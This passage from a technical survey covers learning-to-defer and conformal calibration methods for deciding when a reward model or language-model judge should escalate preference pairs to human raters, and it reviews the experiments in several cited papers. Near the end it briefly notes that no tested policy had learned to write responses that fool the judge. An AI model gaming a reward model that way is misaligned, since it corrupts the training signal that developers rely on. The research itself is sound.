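More importantly for reward models, the algorithm requires the developer to already know the correct label for every training case. With human preferences, that label also comes from people. The algorithm would therefore reduce the number of extra answers needed to measure annotators' accuracy, but not the number needed to establish the correct labels.

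### Choosing what the person sees

A person's chance of being right also depends on the information they have. Suppose a reward model has a 78 percent chance of judging a medical pair correctly. A doctor has an 80 percent chance without looking anything up and a 95 percent chance with the relevant guideline. If we subtract 0.05 for asking the doctor and 0.04 for finding the guideline, the doctor's judgment is worth 0.75 without the guideline and 0.86 with it, compared with 0.78 for the model. The system should therefore escalate only if it also supplies the guideline.

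*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies this joint choice of expert and advice, which the system has to make before it sees what the advice contains. For each expert, the optimal rule finds the advice source with the lowest expected loss, counting no advice as an option, and then compares the experts.

They show that a natural way to train this rule can fail. It uses one score to choose the expert and another to choose the advice, and multiplies their losses. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But for one common type of loss, training ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of that expert's two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second.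 The system therefore chooses the second expert, because the first expert's ranking includes the high cost of advice that the system would never have used with that expert.

Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the expected error of every combination and add the known fees. They tested this on fact-checking, with retrieved passages as the advice. At one of the higher advice prices, their method had an average cost of 0.576, against 0.584 for a standard alternative. The gain is small, and the experts were language models. People might respond differently to the same passages, for example by trusting a misleading one.

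### Does a person's accuracy stay the same?

All of these methods use a person's past answers to predict how well they will do on the next case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) question this in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, because a person's accuracy can change over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent by late morning. A fixed deferral rule would send the radiologists the same kinds of cases all morning despite this drop.

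In CIFAR-10H, nine annotators passed the attention checks but became less accurate during a session, with accuracy falling by more than 10 points between the first and second halves. Such large falls were rare among the dataset's 2,571 annotators, and some may have been due to chance because each annotator labelled only 200 images. The radiologists' results are stronger evidence that accuracy can change within a day.

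Mou and colleagues replace p(person) with a probability that depends on time, and estimate it from the person's recent record. Their method was more accurate than ordinary deferral on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though again with simulated people. The method can measure a person's accuracy only on cases it has escalated. If the system stops sending cases to someone after a run of mistakes, it may never detect that their accuracy has recovered.

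Occasional random choices can prevent this. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) use them in a system where experts can join, leave or change in accuracy. They prove a bound on how much worse the system does than the best fixed rule of a simple kind, chosen with hindsight. Under their assumptions, the bound on the average loss per case halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. But the system needs feedback on whether each chosen answer was correct, and the researchers stress that an expert's reliability has no meaning without a consistent source of truth.

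### A changing pool of raters

Developers usually can't check preference labels against an independent source. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right, but the correct answer to "which response is better?" depends on whose preferences the developer wants to follow. None of these methods was designed for that situation, so the developer has to define p(person) before using them.

One definition of the correct label is the response that most of the rater pool prefers. The probability that a randomly chosen rater is right then equals the majority's share of the pool. In the earlier examples, one pharmacist would be right about the drug doses 98 percent of the time, but one person would be right about the wedding toasts only 55 percent of the time. A majority vote among three people would raise the figure for the toasts to only about 57 percent. A reward model that has seen many similar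 toasts may identify the majority's choice almost every time.

This definition also changes the meaning of p(model), which is now the probability that most people would choose the funny toast. The reward model's 55 percent instead estimates the share of people who would choose it. Putting that number directly into the deferral rule would make the reward model look no better than a single rater.

The training data need at least two independent judgments for each pair. If the developer uses one annotation as both the correct label and the person's answer, people will always appear to be right, and the system will learn to escalate whenever the penalty for escalating is low enough. It is better to have several people judge a random sample of pairs, use the majority judgment as the correct label, and test other raters against it. The sample should include pairs the reward model would normally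 decide without escalating.

Madras and colleagues suggest that a rule trained on some decision-makers could work for others, because people's decisions have common patterns. This is encouraging for a rater pool, where individual differences partly average out. But the average still depends on who is in the pool. Suppose 60 percent of raters are right 90 percent of the time on some kind of prompt, and the rest are right 60 percent of the time. A random rater is then right 78 percent of the time. If a new contractor reduces the share of better raters to 30 percent, this falls to 69 percent. If the reward model is right 72 percent of the time, and escalating is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, the developer should escalate these prompts before the change but not after it.

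A new pool of raters may also have different preferences. If the new raters value short answers more than the old ones did, they will often disagree with the old labels, and a system that tracks accuracy will record this as a decline. Having several new raters judge the same pairs can help to distinguish different preferences from carelessness, because careless raters will often disagree with one another as well, while raters who share a new preference will mostly agree. If the preferences do differ, the developer needs to decide which pool's to follow, and may have to retrain the reward model as well as the router.

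## How can a labelled sample bound the errors a reward model makes on its own?

Chow's rule and the deferral rule both need the probability that a judgment is right, and a reward model's own estimate of that probability may be very inaccurate. Conformal methods don't need the estimate to be accurate. The developer has people label a sample of pairs, counts the reward model's mistakes on them and uses the count to set the threshold. If the reward model's confidence predicts its mistakes poorly, the developer will have to escalate more pairs, but the limit on errors still holds.

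The methods differ in which error rate they limit and in whether the limit holds on average or for nearly every calibration set. Below, α is the highest error rate the developer will tolerate, usually 5 percent.

### A guarantee from ranks

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled pairs and wants to judge one more. Each pair has a score that measures how strongly the reward model disagreed with the person. If the 100 pairs are exchangeable, the new pair's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds for any reward model, however bad, because the argument depends only on the order of the scores.

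Split conformal prediction uses this fact to build a set of plausible answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes the general procedure. For a reward model that compares two responses, it could work like this:

1. Keep n labelled pairs out of the reward model's training data.
2. Give each pair a score of 1 minus the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice.
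3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new pair, put each response in the set if its own score is at most q, which means that the reward model gives it a probability of at least 1 − q.

The set then contains the person's choice with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 labels and α = 5 percent, k is 95, and the set misses the person's choice only if the new score ranks among the 5 largest of the 100. With fewer than 19 labels, k is larger than n, so there is no kth score and every set must contain both responses.

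Suppose q is 0.7, so a response needs a probability of at least 30 percent to enter the set. A reward gap of 2 gives probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. The set is then {A}, and the reward model decides. A gap of 0.5 gives 62 and 38 percent, so the set is {A, B} and the developer escalates the pair. In this case, the developer escalates any pair with a reward gap below about 0.85.

If the reward model is right on more than 95 percent of pairs, q can fall below 0.5, and then some sets are empty. With q = 0.4, a response needs a probability of at least 60 percent to enter the set, so a pair split 55 to 45 gives an empty set. An empty set always misses the person's choice, so the developer should escalate these pairs too.

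The calibration pairs must be new to the reward model because it has already adjusted to its training pairs and will disagree with people less often on them. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states explicitly that, for methods of this kind, the trained model must stay fixed and the calibration and test cases must be exchangeable given its training data. Pairs are exchangeable if they are drawn independently at random from one source, or at random without replacement from a fixed pool. If the developer calibrates on prompts about email and the model then judges prompts about medicine, the pairs are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

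### A coin toss with 95 percent set coverage

When prediction sets contain the right answer for 95 percent of all pairs, the sets that hold a single answer can still be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. Their error rate can be as high as α, the 5 percent miss rate allowed overall, divided by the share of pairs with single-answer sets. If that share is 20 percent, the error rate can reach 25 percent.

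If a reward model's gaps are pure noise, split conformal prediction returns {A, B} for about 90 percent of pairs. On the other 10 percent, the reward model picks one response at random. It misses the person's choice on 5 percent of all pairs, the rate the guarantee allows, even though it is wrong on half the pairs it judges on its own.

Leaving empty sets aside, split conformal prediction limits the joint error rate here, not the selective risk.

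### Conformal risk control

A developer can also limit the joint error rate directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the ranking argument to any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The strictest setting must also meet the target, which is easy here because a reward model that escalates everything makes no errors. The developer picks the least strict threshold that satisfies this condition:

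(n / (n + 1)) × average loss on the calibration set + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. For the joint error rate, the loss is 1 if the reward model accepts its own judgment and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. B is 1, and the condition simplifies to:

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 499 labels and α = 5 percent, the number of accepted errors plus 1 can be at most 5 percent of 500, which is 25, so at most 24 are allowed. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the reward model accepts a 25th error.

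We can see why this works by comparing the developer with an imaginary assistant who also knows the new pair's correct label. The assistant looks at all 500 pairs and picks the least strict threshold with at most 25 accepted errors. Because the pairs are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being an accepted error is at most 25 in 500, or 5 percent. The developer doesn't know the new label and assumes the worst by adding 1 to the error count, so the developer's threshold is at least as strict as the assistant's. A stricter threshold can escalate accepted errors but can't add new ones, so the developer's chance of an accepted error is also at most 5 percent.

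The method isn't much stricter than the limit requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the pairs are independent draws, the confidence scores have no ties, and accepting everything would exceed the limit. With 499 labels, the true joint error rate is then between 4.6 and 5 percent on average.

The limit on selective risk is still much weaker: 12.5 percent if the reward model accepts 40 percent of its judgments.

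### Conformal abstention

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies this loss to question answering, where a language model should say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. In the experiments, the model gives its default answer, then generates ten more with some randomness. The same model judges how many of the ten agree with the default, and this count is the confidence score. The system abstains when the count falls below a threshold set by conformal risk control. The proof uses only a decision, a confidence score and a correct label, so it also applies to a reward model with the reward gap as the score.

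They also had to decide whether an answer matched the reference answer, which is hard to automate when answers are long. They had a language model rate the similarity, checked 100 cases by hand, and found 4 mistakes at the cutoff they chose. The same rule of adding 1 to both the error count and the sample size gives 5 in 101, so they concluded that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

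A developer who uses a stronger model instead of people to label the calibration pairs needs a similar allowance. If that model disagrees with people on 3 percent of pairs, a 5 percent limit on joint errors against its labels becomes an 8 percent limit against people's labels. The allowance for selective risk is larger because all the disagreements might fall on accepted pairs. If 40 percent of pairs are accepted, the allowance is 7.5 percentage points instead of 3.

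### An unlucky calibration set

Conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee, which averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. But the developer has only one. If that set contains unusually few of the reward model's mistakes, the threshold will be too lenient, and every later judgment will use it.

An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how much the result can vary. They used 1,000 images of the gut to set a threshold for a model that outlines polyps, with the aim of missing no more than 10 percent of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits were above 10 percent. Part of this spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images.

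A high-probability guarantee addresses this problem by limiting the error rate to α for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets, often 10 percent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that a marginal guarantee implies a weak version of this. By Markov's inequality, an error rate that averages at most 5 percent can reach 50 percent on at most one calibration set in ten. They tighten this bound by splitting the labels into several parts, calibrating on each and keeping the strictest threshold. With δ = 10 percent, three parts are enough to limit the rate to about 2.7 times α, or 13.6 percent when α is 5 percent. They left this version out of their experiments because it would abstain too often.

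Computing an upper confidence bound for the error rate is more efficient. The bound is the highest true rate that would still leave a 10 percent chance of seeing so few errors in the sample. For 499 labels and a 5 percent limit on joint errors, an exact binomial calculation allows 18 accepted errors, compared with 24 for the marginal guarantee. The developer escalates somewhat more pairs but has 90 percent confidence that the threshold actually in use meets the limit.

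### Why selective risk is harder to control

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the joint rate is the less useful of the two because users can see whether the system answered and want to know how often the answers it gives are right. Their bound on that rate depends on the model's overall accuracy, which they estimate from the share of correct answers in the calibration set. The formula makes no allowance for error in this estimate. If 80 of 100 calibration answers are correct, the true accuracy could easily be 75 percent.

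Conformal risk control can't simply use selective risk as its loss, because a stricter threshold may increase selective risk. If the limit α on selective risk is 5 percent, each accepted error can be scored as 1 − α = +0.95 and each accepted correct judgment as −α = −0.05. Selective risk is within the limit when these scores total zero or less. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) points out that a stricter threshold lowers the total when it removes an error but raises it when it removes a correct judgment.

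The proof fails at its last step, which requires the developer's stricter threshold to be at least as safe as the assistant's. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example of a loss that can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, for which their method's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their simplest repair is to replace each case's loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold. This doesn't help with selective risk. A correct judgment would count as 0 instead of −0.05, because some stricter threshold escalates it. Without negative values to offset the errors, the condition can never hold, so the developer would have to escalate every pair.

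### Fixed-sequence testing

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) control selective risk by testing confidence thresholds in a fixed order. They studied language models that compare two responses, and counted a judgment as correct if it matched the choice of most human annotators. Their method also works for any reward model with a confidence score.

The developer lists thresholds before looking at the labels, then tests them in order, starting with the strictest. For each threshold, the developer counts the accepted judgments and the errors among them, and calculates an upper confidence bound for the selective risk. If the bound is at most α, the threshold passes and the developer tests the next one. At the first failure, the developer stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

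Suppose the limit is 8 percent and δ is 10 percent:

| Smallest gap accepted | Pairs accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | 90% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 5.2% | Pass |
| 2 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 6.4% | Pass |
| 1 | 300 | 21 | 7% | 9.3% | Fail |

The bound of 6.4 percent in the middle row means that if the true error rate were 6.4 percent, 200 judgments would contain 8 or fewer errors only 10 percent of the time. At a gap of 1, the observed rate is still below 8 percent, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 8 percent, so the developer uses a threshold of 2.

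Jung and colleagues prove that the selective risk at the chosen threshold is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Testing many thresholds doesn't raise the chance of failure above δ, here 10 percent. A threshold is unsafe if its true selective risk is above α. The developer can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Later tests can't add to that probability, because the developer reaches them only if this mistake has already happened. The argument holds even if selective risk doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls.

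This reasoning depends on the fixed order, which Jung and colleagues skip over in their written proof. They show that the bound holds at any one threshold, then apply it to the threshold that the data selected. The argument about the first unsafe threshold justifies that second step.

Without a fixed order, the developer would need to correct for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test can be wrong at most 0.5 percent of the time, and the upper bound for 8 errors in 200 rises from 6.4 to about 9 percent, so the threshold of 2 would fail.

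Fixed-sequence testing can fail at the first threshold on the list if that threshold is so strict that it accepts too few pairs. Showing with 90 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 5 percent requires at least 45 accepted calibration pairs, even if the reward model makes no errors on them. If the first threshold accepts only 30, the test fails immediately and the developer has to escalate every pair. The developer can avoid this by using unlabelled pairs beforehand to find a starting threshold that will accept enough.

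The method also extends to a chain of judges. A reward model might send its uncertain pairs to a larger language model, which sends its own uncertain pairs to people. Jung and colleagues calibrate each automated judge on the pairs that earlier judges sent on, and divide δ among the automated judges, so two would get 5 percent each. The overall selective risk is a weighted average of these judges' risks, so it stays within α if each judge's risk does. The guarantee does not cover people's mistakes on the remaining pairs.

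### SCOPE

A developer who uses an upper confidence bound has to escalate some pairs that a marginal guarantee might let the reward model keep. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) aim for a marginal limit on selective risk, which allows more judgments to be accepted.

The confidence score is designed for language model judges whose preference depends on which response comes first. It averages the two probabilities that the judge gives the same response when the pair is presented in each order. The score is based on the entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 50 percent. If the judge gives response A 95 percent when A comes first and 5 percent when it comes second, the average is 50 percent and the entropy is at its maximum. A reward model that scores each response separately has no order to correct for. Its entropy depends only on the size of the reward gap,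 so ranking pairs by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the gap.

To set the threshold, they use the values of +0.95 and −0.05 from before, and accept as many judgments as possible while keeping the total on the calibration set at −1 or below. This is the same as requiring:

accepted errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted judgments

If the reward model accepts 200 calibration pairs and α is 5 percent, it may make at most 9 errors on them. The limit is 9 rather than 10 because a new pair could add one more error. If several thresholds satisfy the condition, the method uses the one that accepts the most pairs, even if some stricter threshold fails.

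Badshah and colleagues state that this limits selective risk to α whenever the calibration and new pairs are exchangeable. Their proof wrongly assumes that swapping the new pair with any calibration pair would leave the threshold unchanged. A swap can change the threshold because it depends on the calibration pairs' labels but not on the new pair's label. They take this step from *LEC* (2025), which describes a similar method for question-answering language models.

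A simple case shows that the claim itself is false. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 10 percent of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Then 10 percent of its accepted judgments are wrong at any threshold, so a method that keeps selective risk below 5 percent must escalate every pair. But in 12 percent of calibration sets (0.9 to the power of 20), the 20 most confident judgments are all correct by luck. The condition then holds with 0 errors in 20 accepted pairs, and the method starts accepting the reward model's judgments, 10 percent of which are wrong.

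### Adding a term for stability

The case above depends on a confidence score that is useless for finding errors. With a good score, the danger is much smaller. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, makes this precise by measuring how far the threshold moves when the developer removes one calibration pair. He starts from a rule that accepts as many judgments as possible while the observed selective risk is at most α, and proves that the true selective risk is no more than:

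α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of confidence scores when any one pair is left out, and E[K] is its average over possible samples. With 499 labels, α = 5 percent and an average K of 5, the limit rises from 5 to 6.9 percent. Removing one pair hardly moves the threshold if the confidence score separates right from wrong judgments well, because the error rate then crosses α at a clear point, but it can move the threshold a long way if the error rate stays near α over a long stretch of the ranking.

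Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90 percent. He estimated the extra term at 0.6 percentage points by resampling the calibration data. Adding this correction raised accuracy on the accepted images from just under 90 percent to slightly above it. But he has no proof that the estimate is reliable, so a developer who uses it has good evidence that the limit holds, but not a complete guarantee.

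Other researchers have also accepted weaker guarantees or added conditions. Lin and Dong use nearly the same rule as Badshah and colleagues but require every stricter threshold to satisfy it too, and they claim only that the limit holds as the number of labels approaches infinity. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise searches from safe settings towards riskier ones. Its finite-sample guarantee requires losses that change smoothly and a threshold that moves little when one calibration case is replaced.

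### The guarantees compared

The last column of the table assumes a limit of 5 percent and 499 labelled pairs, of which the reward model accepts 200. It also assumes a confidence level of 90 percent for methods that have one.

| Method | Error rate it limits | Type of guarantee | Main assumptions | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction, escalating {A, B} | Joint | Marginal | Exchangeable pairs | 24 |
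| Conformal risk control, as in Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Joint | Marginal | Exchangeable pairs; loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter | 24 |
| Upper confidence bound on joint errors | Joint | High-probability | Independent pairs from one source | 18 |
| Angelopoulos | Selective | Marginal, with an extra term | Exchangeable pairs; a reliable estimate of stability | 10, minus a correction |
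| Badshah and colleagues | Selective | Marginal, but the proof fails | Exchangeable pairs are not enough; the score must also rank errors well | 9 |
| Fixed-sequence testing, as in Jung and colleagues | Selective | High-probability | Independent pairs from one source; thresholds listed in advance | 5 |

The rows for joint errors allow 24 or 18 errors no matter how many judgments the reward model accepts, while in the rows for selective risk the limit grows with the number of accepted judgments.

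For a reward model that supplies training data, fixed-sequence testing is the safest of these choices. The developer trains on many judgments made with a single threshold, so a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets gives little assurance about that threshold. Jung and colleagues' theorem also holds even if the confidence score is bad. However, to meet a limit of 5 percent, 200 accepted pairs can contain at most 5 errors, an observed rate of 2.5 percent. More labels narrow the gap between the observed rate and the limit. If the developer also trains on people's labels for the escalated pairs, the joint error rate is what matters, and the less strict marginal methods may be good enough.

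### Why no method can protect every single judgment

All of these guarantees are averages over the pairs that the reward model judges. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Predictions that are right for 95 percent of patients overall could be wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, a reward model with a selective risk of 5 percent could be wrong about every accepted pair that involves a rare drug.

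A developer would prefer a limit that holds for each pair separately, but no method can give a useful one without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that, for numerical predictions, any method with such a guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every input that has no chance of occurring twice.

The same reasoning applies to two responses. For a new pair that isn't in the calibration set, people might prefer A or B, but the calibration data would be the same either way, so the method would build its set the same way too. To have 95 percent set coverage for this pair in both cases, the set must contain each response at least 95 percent of the time. It must therefore contain both at least 90 percent of the time, and the developer escalates nearly everything. For the remaining 10 percent, the method can do no better than choose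 A or B at random.

Protecting groups of pairs instead of single pairs can still require a much stricter overall guarantee. Barber and colleagues prove that guaranteeing 95 percent set coverage for every possible group that makes up at least 10 percent of cases is essentially as demanding as guaranteeing 99.5 percent set coverage overall, because all the misses might fall in one group. With 499 labels, conformal risk control would allow only 1 accepted error at the 99.5 percent level, compared with 24 at 95 percent.

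Developers can set an error limit for each group of prompts, such as medical or coding prompts, if they name the groups in advance and calibrate a separate threshold on labels from each one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls this Mondrian conformal prediction. Ten groups with 499 labels each would take 4,990 labels. The limit is still an average within each group, so a reward model that meets it for medical prompts as a whole may be wrong about most questions on rare drugs.

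## What have judges and reward models that escalate achieved in experiments?

A reward model can meet any error limit by escalating every pair, so meeting the limit doesn't make a method useful by itself. Experiments can show how many judgments a model keeps while staying within the limit, and whether the limit holds on real preference data. Most of these experiments use fixed sets of pairs that people had already labelled. Far fewer test escalation while a policy is being trained.

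### Error limits on fixed test sets

Jung and colleagues tried fixed-sequence testing on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people have compared. Mistral-7B judged the pairs first and passed the ones it was uncertain about to GPT-3.5, which passed its own uncertain pairs to GPT-4. The accepted judgments had to match the majority of human annotators at least 90 percent of the time, which is a selective risk of at most 10 percent. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time drawing 500 labelled pairs at random for calibration and testing on other pairs. They allowed the method to miss the target in 10 percent of runs.

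| Method | Acceptance rate | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 accepts when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with the threshold that just meets the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chain of three judges with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method has no safety margin, so it missed the target in about half the runs. The chain of judges met the target about as often as the theorem guarantees, and accepted only 2 percentage points fewer pairs. That difference doesn't measure the effect of the safety margin alone, because the chain also used two other judges.

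The figures for the second method are hard to reconcile with the same paper's tests of confidence scores, in which GPT-4 judged at most 78.8 percent of TL;DR pairs correctly. If GPT-4 accepts 89.6 percent of pairs, its accuracy on them can't be above 88 percent, even if it would have misjudged every pair it declines. It should therefore almost never reach 90 percent.

A second experiment doesn't have this problem. It used ChatArena, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, with a target of 85 percent. Accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever its confidence was at least 85 percent met the target in 0.1 percent of runs. The chain of judges met it in 91.0 percent of runs and accepted 63.2 percent of pairs.

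These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so their acceptance rates are mostly of historical interest. The success rates are less dated, because the theorem behind them holds for any judge.

Jung and colleagues set aside the pairs that no judge accepted, which were 44.3 percent of the total on TL;DR. They didn't have people judge these pairs, so their results can't show how accurate the complete set of labels would have been.

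Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE, which aims to limit selective risk on average over calibration sets, with four newer open-weight judges. They took 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks and split them evenly between calibration and testing, again with 1,000 random splits. The table shows the acceptance rates when selective risk is limited to 10 percent.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
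|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The average selective risk was between 9.7 and 9.9 percent in all twelve cases, so the limit held even though the proof behind SCOPE fails. This isn't surprising, because the scores here help to find errors, while the counterexample in the previous section relied on a confidence score that was useless for finding them.

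The acceptance rate depends on how close the judge's overall error rate is to the limit. The 32-billion-parameter judge was wrong on 12.0 percent of all RewardBench pairs and had to abstain on very few, but it was wrong on 21.7 percent of MT-Bench pairs and had to abstain on half. With a stricter limit of 5 percent on MT-Bench, the acceptance rate fell to 7.2 percent for the largest judge and 1.8 percent for the smallest.

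Badshah and colleagues also tested Skywork-Critic, the closest model in their study to a reward model, which was trained specifically to choose between two responses. On MT-Bench it accepted 38.0 percent of pairs with an average selective risk of 9.8 percent, but the standard deviation across splits was 2.3 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half the splits had a risk above 10 percent. Part of this spread comes from measuring each result on only about 380 accepted pairs. Still, a developer who calibrates once can't count on getting the average risk.

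### Better confidence scores

A better confidence score lets a judge accept more pairs within the same error limit. Jung and colleagues designed one, called simulated annotators, that imitates asking several people about each pair. They show the judge five past choices by one human annotator and prompt it to predict that annotator's choice on the new pair. They repeat this for four other annotators and average the five probabilities.

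Suppose the judge gives response A probabilities of 90, 80, 90, 40 and 50 percent for the five annotators. The average is 70 percent, so the judge prefers A with 70 percent confidence. An ordinary prompt might have produced 90 percent and hidden the likely disagreement.

On TL;DR, GPT-4's ordinary probabilities differed from its real accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on average. Simulated annotators reduced this difference to 3.9 points. But a developer who sets the threshold from labelled data mostly needs confidence scores that rank correct judgments above wrong ones. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen correct judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50 percent by chance. Simulated annotators raised this figure only from 73.1 to 75.5 percent on TL;DR, but from 64.2 to 72.3 percent on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to chatbots.

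To check whether the gain came from imitating people, the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones. On AlpacaEval, the ranking figure was still 70.5 percent, so most of the improvement there seems to come from averaging over several different prompts. On TL;DR, random choices gave 73.4 percent, so nearly all of the smaller improvement there depended on real choices.

On MT-Bench with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Badshah and colleagues' score, which averages over the two response orders, ranked a correct judgment above a wrong one 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.4 percent for the judge's ordinary probability and 60.0 percent for simulated annotators. Jung and colleagues, in contrast, found that simulated annotators did better than the ordinary probability.

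One likely reason is that Badshah and colleagues implemented simulated annotators by counting votes instead of averaging probabilities. Five votes on two responses can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the score has three possible values and many pairs get the same score.

The same simplification affects their comparison of the two complete methods. With the 14-billion-parameter judge and a limit of 10 percent, SCOPE accepted 50.4 percent of MT-Bench pairs and Jung and colleagues' method accepted 20.0 percent. With only three confidence levels, Jung and colleagues' method could accept either just the unanimous pairs or those plus all the 4–1 pairs. Fixed-sequence testing is stricter than SCOPE, but this comparison greatly exaggerates the difference.

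Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many judgments as simpler methods under the same limit. This figure compares SCOPE with a threshold that has no safety margin and uses the judge's ordinary probability. The gain comes from SCOPE's two-order score, because the threshold could have accepted at least as many pairs as SCOPE if it had used that score too.

Better scores also take more computation. For the two-order score, the judge must read each pair twice, and simulated annotators require five prompts for every judge in the chain. On ChatArena, the chain with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, the chain cost 34 percent less than GPT-4, and the acceptance rate fell only from 63.2 to 60.9 percent.

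### Wrong labels in the calibration set

People make mistakes when they label calibration pairs, and even a few mistakes can sharply lower a judge's acceptance rate. Badshah and colleagues reversed 5 percent of the calibration labels at random and kept the limit at 10 percent. On MT-Bench, the largest judge's acceptance rate fell from 54.8 to 14.7 percent. When they reversed 10 percent of the labels, it fell to 2.2 percent.

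A short calculation explains the collapse. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5.6 percent of the pairs it accepts. After 5 percent of the labels have been reversed, it appears to be wrong on 95 percent of its real errors and 5 percent of its correct judgments. Its apparent error rate is 0.95 × 5.6 + 0.05 × 94.4, or about 10 percent. To meet a limit of 10 percent on these labels, the judge must have a true selective risk of at most about 5.6 percent. If 10 percent of the labels are reversed, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 10 percent of the time.

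Badshah and colleagues consider this failure acceptable because the true error rate stayed below the limit. That result depends on the labeling mistakes being random. If annotators and the judge share a preference for long answers, some of the judge's errors will match the labels and be counted as correct, making the threshold too lenient.

The experiment also gives reason to be careful about setting strict limits for matters of taste. If the calibration labels come from single annotators who differ from the majority on 10 percent of pairs, no reward model can be shown to match those labels more than about 90 percent of the time. This is another reason to calibrate on majority choices.

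The number of labels mattered less than their accuracy. The largest judge accepted 49.9 percent of MT-Bench pairs with 200 calibration pairs and 54.8 percent with 1,000.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar pairs

Badshah and colleagues set thresholds on one benchmark and applied them to another to see what happens when the new pairs differ from the calibration pairs. Thresholds from RewardBench, the easiest of the three benchmarks, led to a selective risk of 14.9 to 20.3 percent on the others, well above the limit of 10 percent. Thresholds from MT-Bench were too strict on RewardBench, where the selective risk was about 3.5 to 5.3 percent.

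The worst case was the 32-billion-parameter judge on Chatbot Arena. The share of pairs accepted at its threshold barely changed, from 98.2 percent on RewardBench to 97.7 percent on Chatbot Arena, so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed the rise in selective risk from 9.8 to 20.3 percent.

Jung and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they randomly divided the language models in ChatArena into two groups, calibrated on pairs of responses from one group and tested on pairs from the other. The method still met its target in more than 90 percent of runs at every target level they tried. With a target of 85 percent, it accepted 55.4 percent of pairs, down from 63.2 percent.

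The two results are compatible. A random division puts strong and weak models in both groups, so the calibration pairs are about as hard as the test pairs on average. But RewardBench pairs are systematically easier for these judges than Chatbot Arena pairs. None of the models in either study had learned to write responses that the judge would score highly, so neither result shows how a threshold performs against a policy that has learned to do this.

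### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

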